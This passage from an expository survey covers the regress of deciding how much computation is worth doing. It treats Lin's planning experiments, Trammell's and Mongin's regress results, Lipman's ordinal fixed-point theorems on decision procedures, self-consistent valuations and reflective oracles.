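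He tested the method on a grid of 100 × 100 cells, where winds affect an agent's progress towards a goal. The table compares the average cost of reaching the goal under the agent's crude starting rule with the average cost under the best possible route, ignoring the cost of planning. The larger the ratio of the first to the second, the more planning could help.

| Test | Starting rule | Best route | Ratio |
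|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, with various costs of planning | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Wind, with various costs of moving | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Planning and moving very costly at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind carries the agent off while it plans | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with more ways to recover | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

Lin compared his method with simpler rules, such as planning for a fixed number of rounds at the start or planning with a fixed probability at each step. In the first two tests, his method beat even the best setting of these rules at every planning penalty he tried. It also did well in the third test, where the penalty for planning was 100 at the start and 10 elsewhere. The agent learned to leave the start quickly and plan later.

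In the fourth test, the method gained little. Most winds blew the agent away from the goal while it planned, so the best policy was to plan for one to three rounds and then go. The agent often did well, but it could not estimate the value of planning in a cell where it had never planned, because it had no record of how the bounds changed there. Its rule in such cells was to plan. Sometimes the wind then carried it to another unfamiliar cell, where it planned again, and so on. This rule caused the failures, and it applied only where the agent was not valuing its planning. In the last test, other winds gave the agent more chances to recover, and it did much better.

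Lin also tried looking several rounds of planning ahead, but this made the results worse, because each prediction relied on earlier predictions and the errors accumulated.

The realistic value of r therefore depends on whether the agent wants the best choice of computation or a good estimate. For the best choice, r is at least 1 with the only general method that Lin describes, and the problems of Conitzer and Sandholm suggest that it can be much larger. For an estimate, r can be far below 1. But an agent that relies on an estimate usually saves effort by not asking whether the estimate was worth making. In Lin's tests, for example, planning and moving count against the agent, but estimating the value of planning does not. The series then stops after two levels, so its sum is finite.

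It is hard to see how an agent could carry out infinitely many levels of reasoning with finite resources. Mongin points out that infinitely many stages could fit into a finite time if each took less time than the last. But each level needs at least one computing step, so if every step uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources, infinitely many levels use an infinite amount.

### A regress in which the values converge

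Trammell's convergence theorem is about uncertainty over which decision theory is right. Suppose a person gives equal credence to two theories. The first values an act at its average payoff. The second values it halfway between its average and worst possible payoffs. A gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal chance is worth ½ under the first theory and ¼ under the second.

At the next level, the person applies both theories to this disagreement, treating ½ and ¼ as two equally likely values. The first theory gives their average, 3/8, and the cautious theory gives 5/16, halfway between 3/8 and ¼. One level further up, the values are 11/32 and 21/64. The gap between the two values shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both converge on 1/3.

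The proof generalises this. It assumes that the person considers only finitely many theories, and that each of them assigns a value in every case. Small changes in the values at one level must lead to only small changes at the next, and the same theory must be right at every level. If the theories assign different values to an act, its value must lie strictly between the highest and the lowest of them. Each level then narrows the range of values, and the other conditions ensure that the range shrinks to a single point. Trammell can drop some of these conditions if the levels continue beyond all the finite ones.

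Even here, the choice may not be settled at any finite level. If the person can have a sure 1/3 instead of the gamble, then at every finite level the first theory ranks the gamble higher and the cautious theory ranks it lower. The two options are exactly equal, but the person can only see this by working out the limit, which takes a few lines of proof and can't be done by going up the levels one at a time.

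The values can also converge on something absurd. Trammell considers a theory that assigns every act the value of its worst possible payoff. This theory violates the last condition because the value it assigns never moves up from the lowest one. Suppose a person gives it only 1% credence at every level, and gives 99% to the theory that an act is worth its average payoff. A gamble that pays 1 with a probability of 99% and 0 otherwise is worth 0.99 at the first level by the average theory, 0.99² at the second, and so on towards 0. From level 917 onwards, it is worth less than a sure payment of 0.0001. If the person also gives some credence to a theory that assigns every act the value of its best possible payoff, the range never shrinks. Trammell admits that he cannot fully rule out such theories.

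Trammell's theorem does not cover the value lost by thinking, because thinking subtracts something at each level. In his regress, the values at a new level always lie within the range of the values at the level below. In the bet on π with r = ½, the value of thinking falls from 18 to 17 and then to 16.5, each lower than all the earlier values. This sequence converges only because the amounts subtracted shrink. Trammell also assumes an agent that reasons perfectly and sets bounded rationality aside, so the person in his theorem loses nothing by moving up the levels.

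### A firm that pays for its own planning

Mongin uses a model of a firm to examine whether choices settle. He adapted it from a more abstract framework that he and B. Walliser published in 1988. The firm must decide how much to produce, and the best amount depends on the wage it pays. A rule assigns an output to every possible wage. At level 1, the firm looks for the rule that gives the highest profit at each wage. Mongin calls this rule r₁* (unrelated to the ratio r above).

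Programmers have to calculate the output, and they earn the same wage as the other workers. At level 2, the firm therefore chooses the rule that gives the highest profit after paying them. Choosing that rule requires more programming, which the firm accounts for at level 3, and so on. As with the symbols U, C and C′, the calculation at each level leaves out its own cost.

Mongin then assumes that a rule costs more if it contains more distinct decisions. Suppose the best output is 100 units at a low wage and 60 at a high wage. The rule at level 1 is "100 if the wage is low, 60 if it is high", which contains two decisions. When the wage is low, the firm could get the same output from the rule "always 100", which contains one decision and so costs less. When the wage is high, it could use "always 60". Level 2 therefore replaces the rule from level 1.

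But the rule at level 2 is to use "always 100" if the wage is low and "always 60" if it is high. This rule also contains two decisions, so level 3 replaces it with a cheaper rule for each wage, and the same happens at every later level. The regress settles only if the same output is best at every wage, because then the rule at level 1 contains only one decision and no cheaper rule can replace it.

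Thorstad summarises Mongin's result as showing that the regress has a solution only for constant procedures, which is broader than what Mongin proves. Mongin's condition is that the best rule at level 1 is constant, and his proof depends on an assumption about costs that he presents as "one particularly easy case". He does say that other plausible assumptions quickly lead to the conclusion that such regresses typically don't converge.

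The firm's output also stays the same at every level in this example. At a low wage, it is always 100 units. The rules keep changing, but they all lead to the same act, provided all constant rules cost the same, as Mongin takes for granted in his proof. The choices in Mongin's example therefore converge immediately by Thorstad's definition of convergence, which depends only on the final act.

With other costs, the output can change. Suppose that at a low wage, producing 100 units earns 50 and producing 60 earns 42, but that "always 100" costs 12 to work out and "always 60" costs 1. Then level 1 recommends 100 units, but level 2 recommends 60, because 42 − 1 = 41 is more than 50 − 12 = 38. Mongin stresses that nothing prevents such reversals. But the output would keep changing forever only if the costs kept reversing the ranking at higher levels, and his assumption about distinct decisions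 doesn't guarantee that. If all the rules at each level cost the same, subtracting the cost doesn't change their ranking, so the rule from level 1 remains among the best at every level.

The result depends on other features of the model too. Mongin points out that the wage affects the costs at every level, and that the regress would "completely change in character" if it did not. The model also includes only the cost of calculating the best output, not the cost of finding out what the options are and how profitable each would be. Nor can the firm switch from maximising to a different method.

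### Does this make optimising irrational?

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that intelligent action can't always need prior planning, since the planning would then need planning of its own, without end. Mongin replies that an infinite regress is not enough to refute a theory. Game theorists often assume that all the players know the rules, that they all know that they all know them, and so on forever. This regress is harmless because one can define the same assumption without an infinite series. Mongin counts a regress of decisions as vicious only if the recommendations never settle.

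Mongin goes further than Herbert Simon did and argues that optimising can be irrational. Simon had argued that people can be rational without optimising, and that an agent can do better by looking for an option that is good enough, but he still regarded optimising as one form of rationality. Mongin's test is whether a principle of choice is reflectively coherent, which means that it leads to the same conclusions when the agent also applies the principle to their own way of applying it. He compares a principle that fails this test to a policy of promoting tolerance by killing intolerant people. Optimising fails the test when the regress doesn't converge, and Mongin takes that as a good reason to give it up in that situation.

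Mongin argues that economists who want to describe people as optimisers cannot dismiss the higher levels on the grounds that people reason through only a few. If people optimise up to some level and no further, there is a presumption that they aren't really optimising. If they optimise at the higher levels without being aware of it, the economist has to specify the costs at those levels, and the regress returns in the economist's theory.

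This answer works against an economist who insists that people optimise at every level, but less well against someone who only wants to know what a limited agent should do. If the rules keep changing but the output stays at 100, the firm has no practical reason to produce anything else. Mongin's case is stronger where the recommended act keeps changing. He also describes what he has as an argument, "not an impossibility theorem", and says it works if the defenders of optimising bear the burden of proof.

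Another objection is that every principle of choice leads to a regress, so the problem cannot count against optimising in particular. Mongin replies that some routines do settle. A firm could optimise up to a certain level and, at every higher level, keep the rule from the level below, so that nothing changes above that point. Mongin concedes that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. In the example with the reversed ranking, a firm that adopts it at level 2 will produce 60 units, even if looking at level 3 would have shown that 100 was better.

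## Does the list of options, with every way of thinking about them, reach a fixed point?

Mongin's firm swaps one rule for another at every level. Lipman built the regress differently in 1991 and reached the opposite conclusion about optimising. In his version, each level keeps a list of the agent's acts and the ways of thinking from the levels below, and adds new ways of thinking to it. He proved that such a list can include every way the agent could think about the options on it, although the construction usually needs more levels than there are whole numbers.

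### The 500-digit number

An agent can take 100 dollars for certain or a gamble that pays 200 dollars if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. Under the standard theory, the agent would take the better option, because it can see all 500 digits and knows what a prime is. Lipman's agent doesn't know which option is better.

Lipman represents the agent's first impression of its acts by a set of states, S₀, and a utility function that gives each act a value in each state. Here S₀ has two states: the number is prime, or it isn't. One of them is logically impossible, like nine of the ten digits in the bet on π, but the agent has not ruled it out. Suppose the agent thinks the number is 60% likely to be prime. (Lipman's example gives only the payoffs, so the probabilities and costs here and below are illustrative.) The gamble is then worth 0.4 × 200 = 80 on average, so an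 agent that had to choose without thinking would take the 100.

In this model, a computation is a function from states to words in a set L, which Lipman calls the language. L might contain all the strings of 0s and 1s that a computer can print, or all the sentences of English. A test for primality returns "yes" in one state and "no" in the other, so the agent can tell from the word which state it is in. A function that returns the same word in both states is also a computation, but the agent learns nothing from it.

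A decision procedure is a tree. At the root, the agent either acts, which ends the procedure, or runs a computation. Each word the computation might return has its own branch, and at the end of each branch the agent again acts or runs a computation. A history is a record of the computations so far and the words they returned. If the agent runs the primality test once and then acts, it has four procedures to choose from, because it can follow each of the two words with either act. In the sensible one, the agent takes the 100 after "yes" and the gamble after "no".

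Every history has a finite length, but Lipman allows procedures that go on computing forever. No general method can determine whether a given program will stop, so he sees no reason to assume that the agent can recognise the procedures that never do.

### New options and new uncertainty

The first list, D₀, contains the two acts. The next, D₁, contains every procedure the agent could build from computations about S₀. It includes the two acts, since an act is a procedure that runs no computations. An agent that runs the test and follows the result gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140 on average, before costs. But the states in S₀ don't specify the cost of the test, so Lipman adds another set of states, S₁, for what the agent doesn't know about the procedures in D₁. A full state is now a pair, such as "the number is prime and the test is expensive". D₂ contains every procedure the agent could build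 from computations about these pairs. The agent will be unsure about some of those procedures too, which requires another set of states, and so on.

| Level | Option | What the agent doesn't know about it | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the 100 | Nothing | 100 |
| 0 | Take the gamble | Whether the number is prime | 80 |
| 1 | Run the test and follow the result | Whether the test costs 10 or 90 | 90 |
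| 2 | Find out the cost of the test, then run it only if it is cheap | Whether finding out costs 5 or 35 | 95 |
| 3 | Find out what finding out costs, then go on only if that is cheap | Whether this first step costs 1 or 3 | 103 |

The two possible costs at each level are equally likely. At level 2, the agent runs the test if it costs 10, which is worth 130, and takes the 100 if the test costs 90. That averages 115, or 95 after the average fee of 20. At level 3, the agent goes on to level 2 if the fee is 5, which is worth 110, and takes the 100 if the fee is 35. That averages 105, or 103 after the average cost of 2. An economist who stopped at level 1 or 2 would predict that this agent takes the 100 at once. With level 3 on the list, the agent expects to do better by first thinking about its thinking.

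Lipman assumes that the values in the last column stay the same when more levels are added. His reason is that the modeller adds the options, so the agent's view of its old options shouldn't depend on how many the modeller has added so far. In the regress of Ortega and colleagues, every new level subtracts another penalty from the value of the same policy. On Lipman's list, a penalty lowers the value only of the procedures that incur it, so there is no regress of values.

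They still need a source, and Lipman treats them as the agent's "gut-level" view of its options before any computation. The agent needs no computation to have this view of the whole list, or to pick the option it ranks highest.

That leaves the question of whether the list can be complete. Let U(O) stand for the agent's uncertainty about the options on a list O, and let D(U(O)) stand for all the procedures with which it could act or try to reduce that uncertainty. Lipman is looking for a list with

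O = D(U(O))

which is a fixed point, because adding another level returns the same list.

### Why a computation can't reveal everything

If every function from states to words counts as a computation, no list of options is complete. With two words, "yes" and "no", there are 4 functions on 2 states, 1,024 on 10 states and more than 10³⁰ on 100 states. Each function corresponds to the subset of states in which it returns "yes". Georg Cantor proved that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. Suppose some list is complete and a set of states S describes all the agent's uncertainty about it. The list includes at least one procedure for every function on S, so it has more options than S has states. Lipman asks how S could then capture everything the agent might not know about those options.

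The difference in size doesn't quite prove that the list keeps growing, because a few states can describe the uncertainty about a great many options if one unknown fact, such as the speed of the agent's computer, affects all of them. But Lipman assumes that whenever a level adds new procedures, the agent is unsure about something new. If every function counts as a computation, some computation depends on this new uncertainty together with all the earlier kinds. Procedures that use that computation are not on any lower list, so they bring more uncertainty, and the list keeps growing.

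Lipman's remedy is to limit how much one computation can reveal. Each level contributes one aspect to the agent's uncertainty, such as whether the number is prime or what the test costs. A computation uses an aspect if changing that aspect alone can change the word the computation returns. Lipman allows each computation to use at most ξ (xi) aspects. He doesn't find this very restrictive, because ξ can be a huge infinite number as long as it doesn't grow with the levels. For a computer that reads its inputs one at a time and has to finish, ξ is finite.

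He also describes a weaker limit, which only requires that the aspects used by any one computation form a set. In general, no single level then completes the list. All the levels together do, but the combined list may have too many options to be a set in the mathematical sense.

### Why the finite levels usually aren't enough

Even with a limit on computations, the list is usually still incomplete after all the finite levels (0, 1, 2 and so on). The list at the next level, ω (omega), contains all and only the options that appear at some finite level. The states from the finite levels therefore describe all the agent's uncertainty about these options.

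But the agent can combine its computations in a way that none of these lists contains. It can run the primality test, then find out how much computation the test takes, then find out how much computation that second step takes, and so on, going up one level at each step. Because this procedure uses computations from every finite level, it is not on the list at any finite level, and so it is not on the list at level ω either.

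Nobody would want to follow this procedure, because the agent would consider each cost too late and never act. It still belongs on a complete list of options, because the agent could follow it. But if the agent ranks it below the sure 100, leaving it out doesn't change the choice.

Requiring every procedure to stop is not always enough either. Suppose that a computation can return any whole number, and that after receiving the number n the agent runs a computation from level n and then acts. This procedure takes only two steps, but no list at a finite level contains it, because the first computation can return a number higher than any given level. If ξ is infinite, a single step can cause the same problem, since one computation can use an aspect from every finite level.

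### Levels beyond the finite ones

Lipman therefore continues past ω. The agent is unsure about the procedures it can build at level ω, which leads to levels ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and then to ω + ω. The numbers that mark these positions are called ordinals. A limit ordinal, such as ω or ω + ω, has no ordinal immediately before it. The list at each limit ordinal contains everything from the levels below and nothing else.

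Whether that list is complete depends on how many steps it takes to approach the ordinal from below. The cofinality of a limit ordinal is the length of the shortest increasing sequence of smaller ordinals that eventually passes every ordinal below the limit. No finite sequence of whole numbers passes every whole number, but 1, 2, 3 and so on does, so the cofinality of ω is ω. Although ω + ω is larger, the sequence ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on passes every ordinal below it in the same number of steps, so its cofinality is also ω. A procedure that queries a higher level at each step can therefore be missing from the list at ω + ω, just as it was from the list at ω.

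The first uncountable ordinal, ω₁, is different because no countable sequence of smaller ordinals climbs all the way up to it. A set is countable if one can number its members first, second, third and so on without leaving any out. ω₁ has uncountably many ordinals before it, although each of those has only countably many before it. Given any countable sequence of ordinals below ω₁, some ordinal below ω₁ is larger than all of its members. The climb therefore takes ω₁ steps, so ω₁ is its own cofinality.

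By Lipman's Theorem 1, the list at any limit ordinal α is complete if and only if the cofinality of α is greater than both ξ and the number of histories of any procedure the agent could build from the computations available at α.

To see why, let the rank of a computation be the lowest level at which the agent can use it to build procedures. Suppose first that the cofinality of α is large enough. One computation uses at most ξ aspects, too few for their levels to have supremum α, so its rank is below α. A procedure runs at most one computation after each history, so it also has too few computations for their ranks to have supremum α. All its computations are therefore available at some level below α, so the procedure is already on a list below α. Hence no procedure at level α is new.

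If the cofinality of α is too small, the agent can build a procedure that no lower list contains. If ξ is at least as large as the cofinality, a single computation can use a series of aspects that climbs to α. If some procedure has at least as many histories as the cofinality, the agent can run computations after different histories, with ranks that climb to α. The simplest case is a procedure with a computation from every finite level.

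Theorem 2 limits the number of histories. A computation can return at most as many different words as L contains. If L has m words, there are at most m histories after one computation, m² after two and mⁿ after n, so a procedure has at most

1 + m + m² + m³ + …

histories. L is countable if it consists of strings of 0s and 1s or of English sentences, and the sum is then countable too. If ξ is also finite or countable, the list is complete at level ω₁. As long as procedures can go on forever, it is not complete at any earlier level.

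For any size of L and any ξ, some limit ordinal has a large enough cofinality. The two theorems therefore imply that some level always completes the list. Later levels add no options or uncertainty, so the options converge.

### An agent with a deadline

By Theorem 1, the finite levels are enough if ξ is finite and every procedure has finitely many histories. A procedure has finitely many histories if each computation can return only finitely many words and there is a limit on how many steps the procedure can take. For instance, if an agent has time for ten computations that return "yes" or "no", a procedure has at most 2,047 histories, including the empty one at the start.

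Lipman considers such conditions rather strong. For many problems there is no obvious limit on how long the agent can take, and there should usually be time for one more computation. But he notes that different procedures may have different limits, so every procedure can eventually stop even if one more computation is always possible.

He accepts a limit for an agent that has a finite time to decide and needs at least some minimum time for each computation. If an agent has an hour and each computation takes at least a second, it can run at most 3,600 of them. If it also takes time to print each letter of a word and to read each aspect, the other conditions hold too. So any agent with a real deadline can do without the uncountable levels.

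A deadline doesn't make the list finite, because every finite level still adds at least the procedure of asking one question about that level and then taking the 100. Most of these additions are useless, however. The option from level 3 in the example needs up to three computations, one for the cost of finding out, one for the cost of the test and one for the test itself. A similar option from level 4 would need a fourth. An agent with time for only three could ask about level 4 but couldn't use the answer, unless it also revealed something about the levels below. If it didn't, the agent could ignore almost all of the list without loss.

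The list can also be complete at a finite level if the agent is certain about everything from that level on. In the example, this would happen if the agent knew that the first step at level 3 cost exactly 2 and was equally sure about the other new procedures. Lipman thinks this is far too strong as a general assumption, because the agent's uncertainty about its procedures represents the limits of its rationality.

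### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Game theorists had already dealt with a similar regress. A bidder at an auction has beliefs about what a painting is worth, about what a rival believes it is worth, about what the rival thinks the bidder believes, and so on. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, showed that this hierarchy closes using only the finite levels. The probability of an event that involves infinitely many levels follows from the probabilities at the finite ones, just as the probability that a fair coin lands heads forever is the limit of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which is 0. Lipman explains why his own hierarchy usually needs more than the finite levels.

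The endless procedure can't simply be valued as a limit too, because the values of shortened versions need not approach its value. If the agent stops after n steps and takes the 100, the shortened procedure is on a finite list, and it resembles the endless one more closely as n grows. But if the successive computations cost 1, ½, ¼ and so on, every shortened procedure is worth more than 98, while an agent that follows the endless one pays 2 in total and never collects the 100. Lipman sees no good reason to assume continuity, which would require the values to approach that of the endless procedure, so he needs the longer sequence of levels.

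Later work on beliefs makes the contrast less sharp. Mertens and Zamir's proof depends on topological assumptions about what it means for beliefs to be close to each other. Heifetz and Samet proved in 1998 that a universal type space, which contains every possible type of player, exists even without these assumptions. But according to *Coherent beliefs are not always types* (1999), without them some coherent hierarchies of beliefs don't describe any possible type. To separate the universal space from these extra hierarchies, the paper uses a process that continues past the finite levels, as Lipman's does.

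The economist Meier found a parallel to the power-set problem using finitely additive probabilities, a looser kind than usual. A universal space exists if the sets of states that must have a probability satisfy a condition based on a fixed regular cardinal, an infinite number that is its own cofinality. If every set of states must have a probability, no universal space exists, so the construction needs some restriction on these sets, just as Lipman's needs some restriction on computations.

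### What a complete list guarantees

A complete list includes every way the agent could check or improve its view of the options. If the agent thought its ranking too unreliable to act on, some procedure for checking it would rank higher than acting. Lipman concludes that the agent must choose the option it perceives as best, and asks what could lead it to take any other. On this view, an economist can consistently assume both that an agent has limited rationality and that it chooses its decision procedure optimally.

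The option the agent thinks is best can still be a poor one. Only about one in 1,150 numbers with 500 digits is prime. If someone picked the number in the example at random, the gamble is worth almost 200, and the agent should accept it immediately. But with its 60% estimate, the agent prefers the option from level 3, which yields about 118 on average (if the agent is right about the costs). As with the agent that was wrongly sure about the digit of π, considering more levels doesn't correct the estimate.

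Lipman's theorems also don't rule out a complete list on which every option is worse than some other option. They require almost no assumptions about the agent's values, so they are very general but too weak to guarantee that any option ranks highest.

Lipman also points out that no procedure resolves the uncertainty about itself. In the example, the agent could learn beforehand whether the first step at level 3 costs 1 or 3, but only by following another procedure, whose own cost would be uncertain. A complete list contains every feasible way of reducing the uncertainty, but the agent always has some uncertainty that it cannot remove before it chooses.

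Lipman's proof also shows only that a suitable set of options, states and values exists, not how to find it for a particular agent. Deriving the agent's perceptions from the facts of the problem is difficult, and he leaves that to later work.

This limits what an economist can predict. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, remarks that rational choice in general has no predictive power for a single decision, because one can always explain a choice by saying that the agent considered it best. Likewise, whatever the agent does with the 500-digit number, some set of perceptions would make it the best option on the list. Lipman acknowledges that useful results require further assumptions about the perceptions. He made such assumptions in two working papers, one about games and one about why real contracts leave so much out.

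### Whose problem is it?

As the levels continue past the finite ones, Thorstad finds it less and less plausible that they describe a problem a limited agent faces. The agent's gut-level view makes the difficulty worse because it covers every procedure on the list, and neither a brain nor a computer can store a separate value for each of infinitely many procedures. An agent could work out a value when it needed one, but that would be another computation, and the regress would start again.

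Lipman replies that only the modeller goes through the levels, so their number doesn't matter once the modeller has correctly described the agent's options. Thorstad accepts part of this, since he too treats the regress as a claim about which problem an agent faces, not about how the agent must picture it. But he doubts that anyone faces a problem of this kind.

Lipman later changed his approach to the impossible states, and with it his reply. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), he considers an agent who must choose between 100 dollars and a box whose contents depend on the 10,000th digit of √2. He gives three reasons for not just adding impossible states to the standard theory. First, if the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, the theory needs at least 100,000 states, and the agent must have preferences over every way of attaching payoffs to them, which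 is a lot to ask of an agent with limited powers of reasoning. Second, some of the states would be very strange. If the box holds 200 × 1 dollars and the agent hasn't realised that this is 200 dollars, there must be a state in which 200 × 1 is not 200. Third, the standard theory requires sensible preferences after any information, even the contradictory information that envelope a holds 10 dollars more than b, b holds 10 more than c, and c holds 10 more than a.

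Lipman's new method starts with the states that really are possible and infers the impossible ones from the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers the 100 dollars although the box holds 200, it must think the box could be empty, so the modeller adds an impossible state in which the box is empty. The states and their probabilities are then just a way to represent what the agent prefers. He calls the regress "moot" for such a model, because it makes no sense to ask how the agent manages a complicated task if the task is only the modeller's description of what the agent does.

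Economists have long defended the standard theory in a similar way. In an example from Rubinstein, a consumer always spends the same share of their income on each of two goods. This may be just a habit, but the consumer behaves as if they were maximising a certain utility function, which is all an economist needs for many purposes. Rubinstein also mentions the idea that rationality is a constraint on the modeller rather than an assumption about the world. Without this constraint, so many models would fit the facts that the choice between them would seem arbitrary. For economists who use the theory this way, Lipman's result is a good reason not to worry about the regress.

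The reply is much weaker if the aim is to advise the agent. As Thorstad describes it, people use theories of this type to claim that a rational agent should take the best option at the limit, and that whatever follows from that option is rational too. To follow this advice, an agent would have to do the computation needed to find that option, and couldn't leave it to the modeller.

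## Can a valuation agree with the results it produces, and is agreement enough?

Lipman's agent ranks its options by first impressions and never checks those impressions against the results. An agent that meets the same kind of problem many times can act on its valuation, record the results, and correct the valuation wherever they differ from it.

Let T stand for this operation. It starts with a valuation v and lets the agent act and think by v in many similar problems. It then replaces the number for each option with the average result the agent obtained from that option. If the agent never took an option, there is no result to record, so T keeps the old number. A valuation is self-consistent if T returns it unchanged:

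v = T(v)

This approach has an advantage over the regress of Ortega and colleagues, in which the calculation at each level left out what it used up itself. Whatever the agent uses up on thinking, at any level, has already reduced the result by the time the agent records it. In the bet on π with r = ¾, an agent that works through many levels ends up with little more than 12 on average. If it sometimes bets blind instead, and gets 15, it will see from its record that the long valuation was a mistake. But the record helps only if similar problems come up again, and only with options the agent has tried.

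### A rating that refutes itself

Some problems have no self-consistent valuation. Suppose an agent must take an option that gives a reward of 1 if the agent rates it below ½, and 0 otherwise. No rating equals the reward it produces, and an agent that keeps correcting its rating to match the last reward will switch between 0 and 1 forever.

Something similar can happen when an agent rates its own quick calculations. If it rates them as reliable, it stops checking them and makes mistakes, but if it rates them as unreliable, it checks them and the mistakes disappear.

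Randomising fixes the first example. If a fair coin decides the option's payoff when its rating is exactly ½, its average payoff at that rating is ½, so ½ is self-consistent. Without the coin, T drops from 1 to 0 as the rating passes ½, without taking any value in between, including the ½ the agent needs.

A steep but continuous drop would also allow a fixed point. Suppose the option returns 1 for ratings up to 0.49 and 0 for ratings from 0.51, with the result falling evenly in between. A rating of ½ then returns ½. A fixed point always exists if ratings and results both lie between 0 and 1 and T is continuous. At a rating of 0 the result can't be lower than the rating, and at a rating of 1 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some rating from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to valuations with any finite number of entries.

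The agent may still fail to reach the fixed point. If it starts with a rating of 0.501 in the gradual version and adopts each result as its new rating, the rating falls to 0.45, then alternates between 1 and 0. If it moves only a hundredth of the way towards each result, the rating falls to about 0.5005 and gets steadily closer to ½.

### Reflective oracles

The same difficulty arises when agents try to predict each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs, and each has the other's code. If each runs the other's program to see what it will choose, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever chooses. If they could predict each other perfectly, the one about to lose could always win by changing its choice.

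*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with an oracle, a device that answers questions about programs. Given a program and a number p, the oracle answers yes if the program will return 1 with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The programs can put questions to the same oracle, even about themselves.

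For example, a program can query a reflective oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability above ½, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle answers by tossing a fair coin. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. This is the same repair as in the payoff example, and it works for all programs and questions at once.

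To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues use two infinite tables. One gives the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program returns 1. The first table must give the right answers about the programs in the second, and the second must correctly describe what those programs do when they receive the answers in the first. A pair of tables that meets both requirements is a fixed point. The proof uses an extension of Kakutani's theorem, which covers operations that allow a set of results instead of only one, because the oracle may answer yes with any probability when a program's probability of returning 1 is exactly p.

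An agent can use the oracle to choose between two options with utilities from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a program that returns 1 with probability

(expected utility of the second option − expected utility of the first + 1) / 2

which is above ½ exactly when the second option is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above ½, and takes the second option if the answer is yes. In the bet on π, dividing the payoffs by 30 gives 0.5 for betting blind and 0.6 for computing first. The probability is then 0.55, so the agent computes. The method also works if the result depends on other agents that use the same oracle, because none of them has to run the others' programs.

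Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to it. Many games have several equilibria, and some are worse than others for everyone. Suppose two agents each choose between an old and a new standard. Each gets 1 if both choose the new one, ½ if both choose the old one, and 0 if they differ. Under one reflective oracle both choose the new standard, and under another both choose the old one. Under a third, each picks the new standard with probability ⅓, and they average only ⅓. Each agent predicts the other correctly in all three cases.

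### Why a limited agent can't use one

No program can compute the probabilities of a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, a second program could use it to estimate, to within ⅓, the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether the second program will return 1. The second program could then return 0 if the estimate was above ½ and 1 otherwise. Because this program is deterministic, a reflective oracle would have to give a definite yes or no about it, and the estimate would be accurate enough to tell which. The program would then return the opposite of the oracle's prediction, so the oracle would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction only because programs can receive its random answers but can't compute their probabilities.

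*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the correct answers. The program builds partial oracles, the k-th of which covers only the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It tests the k-th oracle by running the program that each question is about for at most k steps. But nobody can tell how long this process must run before its estimates are close, so an agent that stopped it at a deadline would get an answer without knowing whether the answer was any good.

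An agent with an oracle can also make consistent predictions about its own later choices. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that plans ahead with unlimited computing power. Self-AIXI, a variant from 2023, predicts what it will do later instead of planning, and values each act on the assumption that the prediction is right. This makes sense only if the agent's actual policy, or way of choosing, is among those it considers possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a set of policies that meets this condition. The 2023 work also suggested that Self-AIXI ends up choosing as well as AIXI, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the argument for this still has gaps.

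### A false rating that nobody tests

The bet on π shows how a self-consistent valuation can lead to a bad decision. Suppose an agent makes this bet repeatedly, each time on a new digit, and computes the digit only if it estimates that the gain from computing exceeds the cost of 2. The true gain averages 5 (20 instead of 15).

| Agent's rating of the gain | What it does | Rating after T | Average result |
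|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bets blind | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | Bets blind | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | Computes | 5 | 18 |
| 5 | Computes | 5 | 18 |
| 8 | Computes | 5 | 18 |

A rating of 5 is self-consistent, and so is every rating from 0 to 2, because an agent with such a low rating never computes and so never learns what computing would bring. Its estimate that betting blind is worth 15 is correct, so all its experience agrees with its valuation, yet it earns on average 3 less per bet than it would by computing. A rating above 2, even one that is much too high, corrects itself after one application of T. The agent therefore discovers when it overrates computing, but not when it underrates computing so much that it stops.

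An agent can also end up with a low rating through bad luck. Computing gains 10 on a bet if the digit is odd and 0 if it is even, since the agent would then have won anyway. An agent that computes once, sees a gain of 0 and adopts that as its rating will never compute again. If odd and even digits are equally common, this would happen to half of all agents that judged by one trial.

The optimality equation for computations doesn't have these extra solutions, because it assigns a value to every computation, whether or not the agent would run it. If the bet on π is given a rating of 0, the equation returns 5, because the agent's model of the problem still gives an average of 20 after computing. T replaces the model with experience, which protects the agent from the model's errors where it has experience but leaves its initial ratings unchanged elsewhere. The equation, however, relies on the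 model even where experience would contradict it.

### What exploration adds

The simplest remedy is to compute occasionally even when the rating is low. If the agent computes in one bet out of a hundred, chosen at random, it will eventually learn that the gain averages 5. A rating of 0 is then no longer a fixed point, which leaves 5 as the only one. If computing really were useless, the agent would lose an average of 0.02 per bet on these tests.

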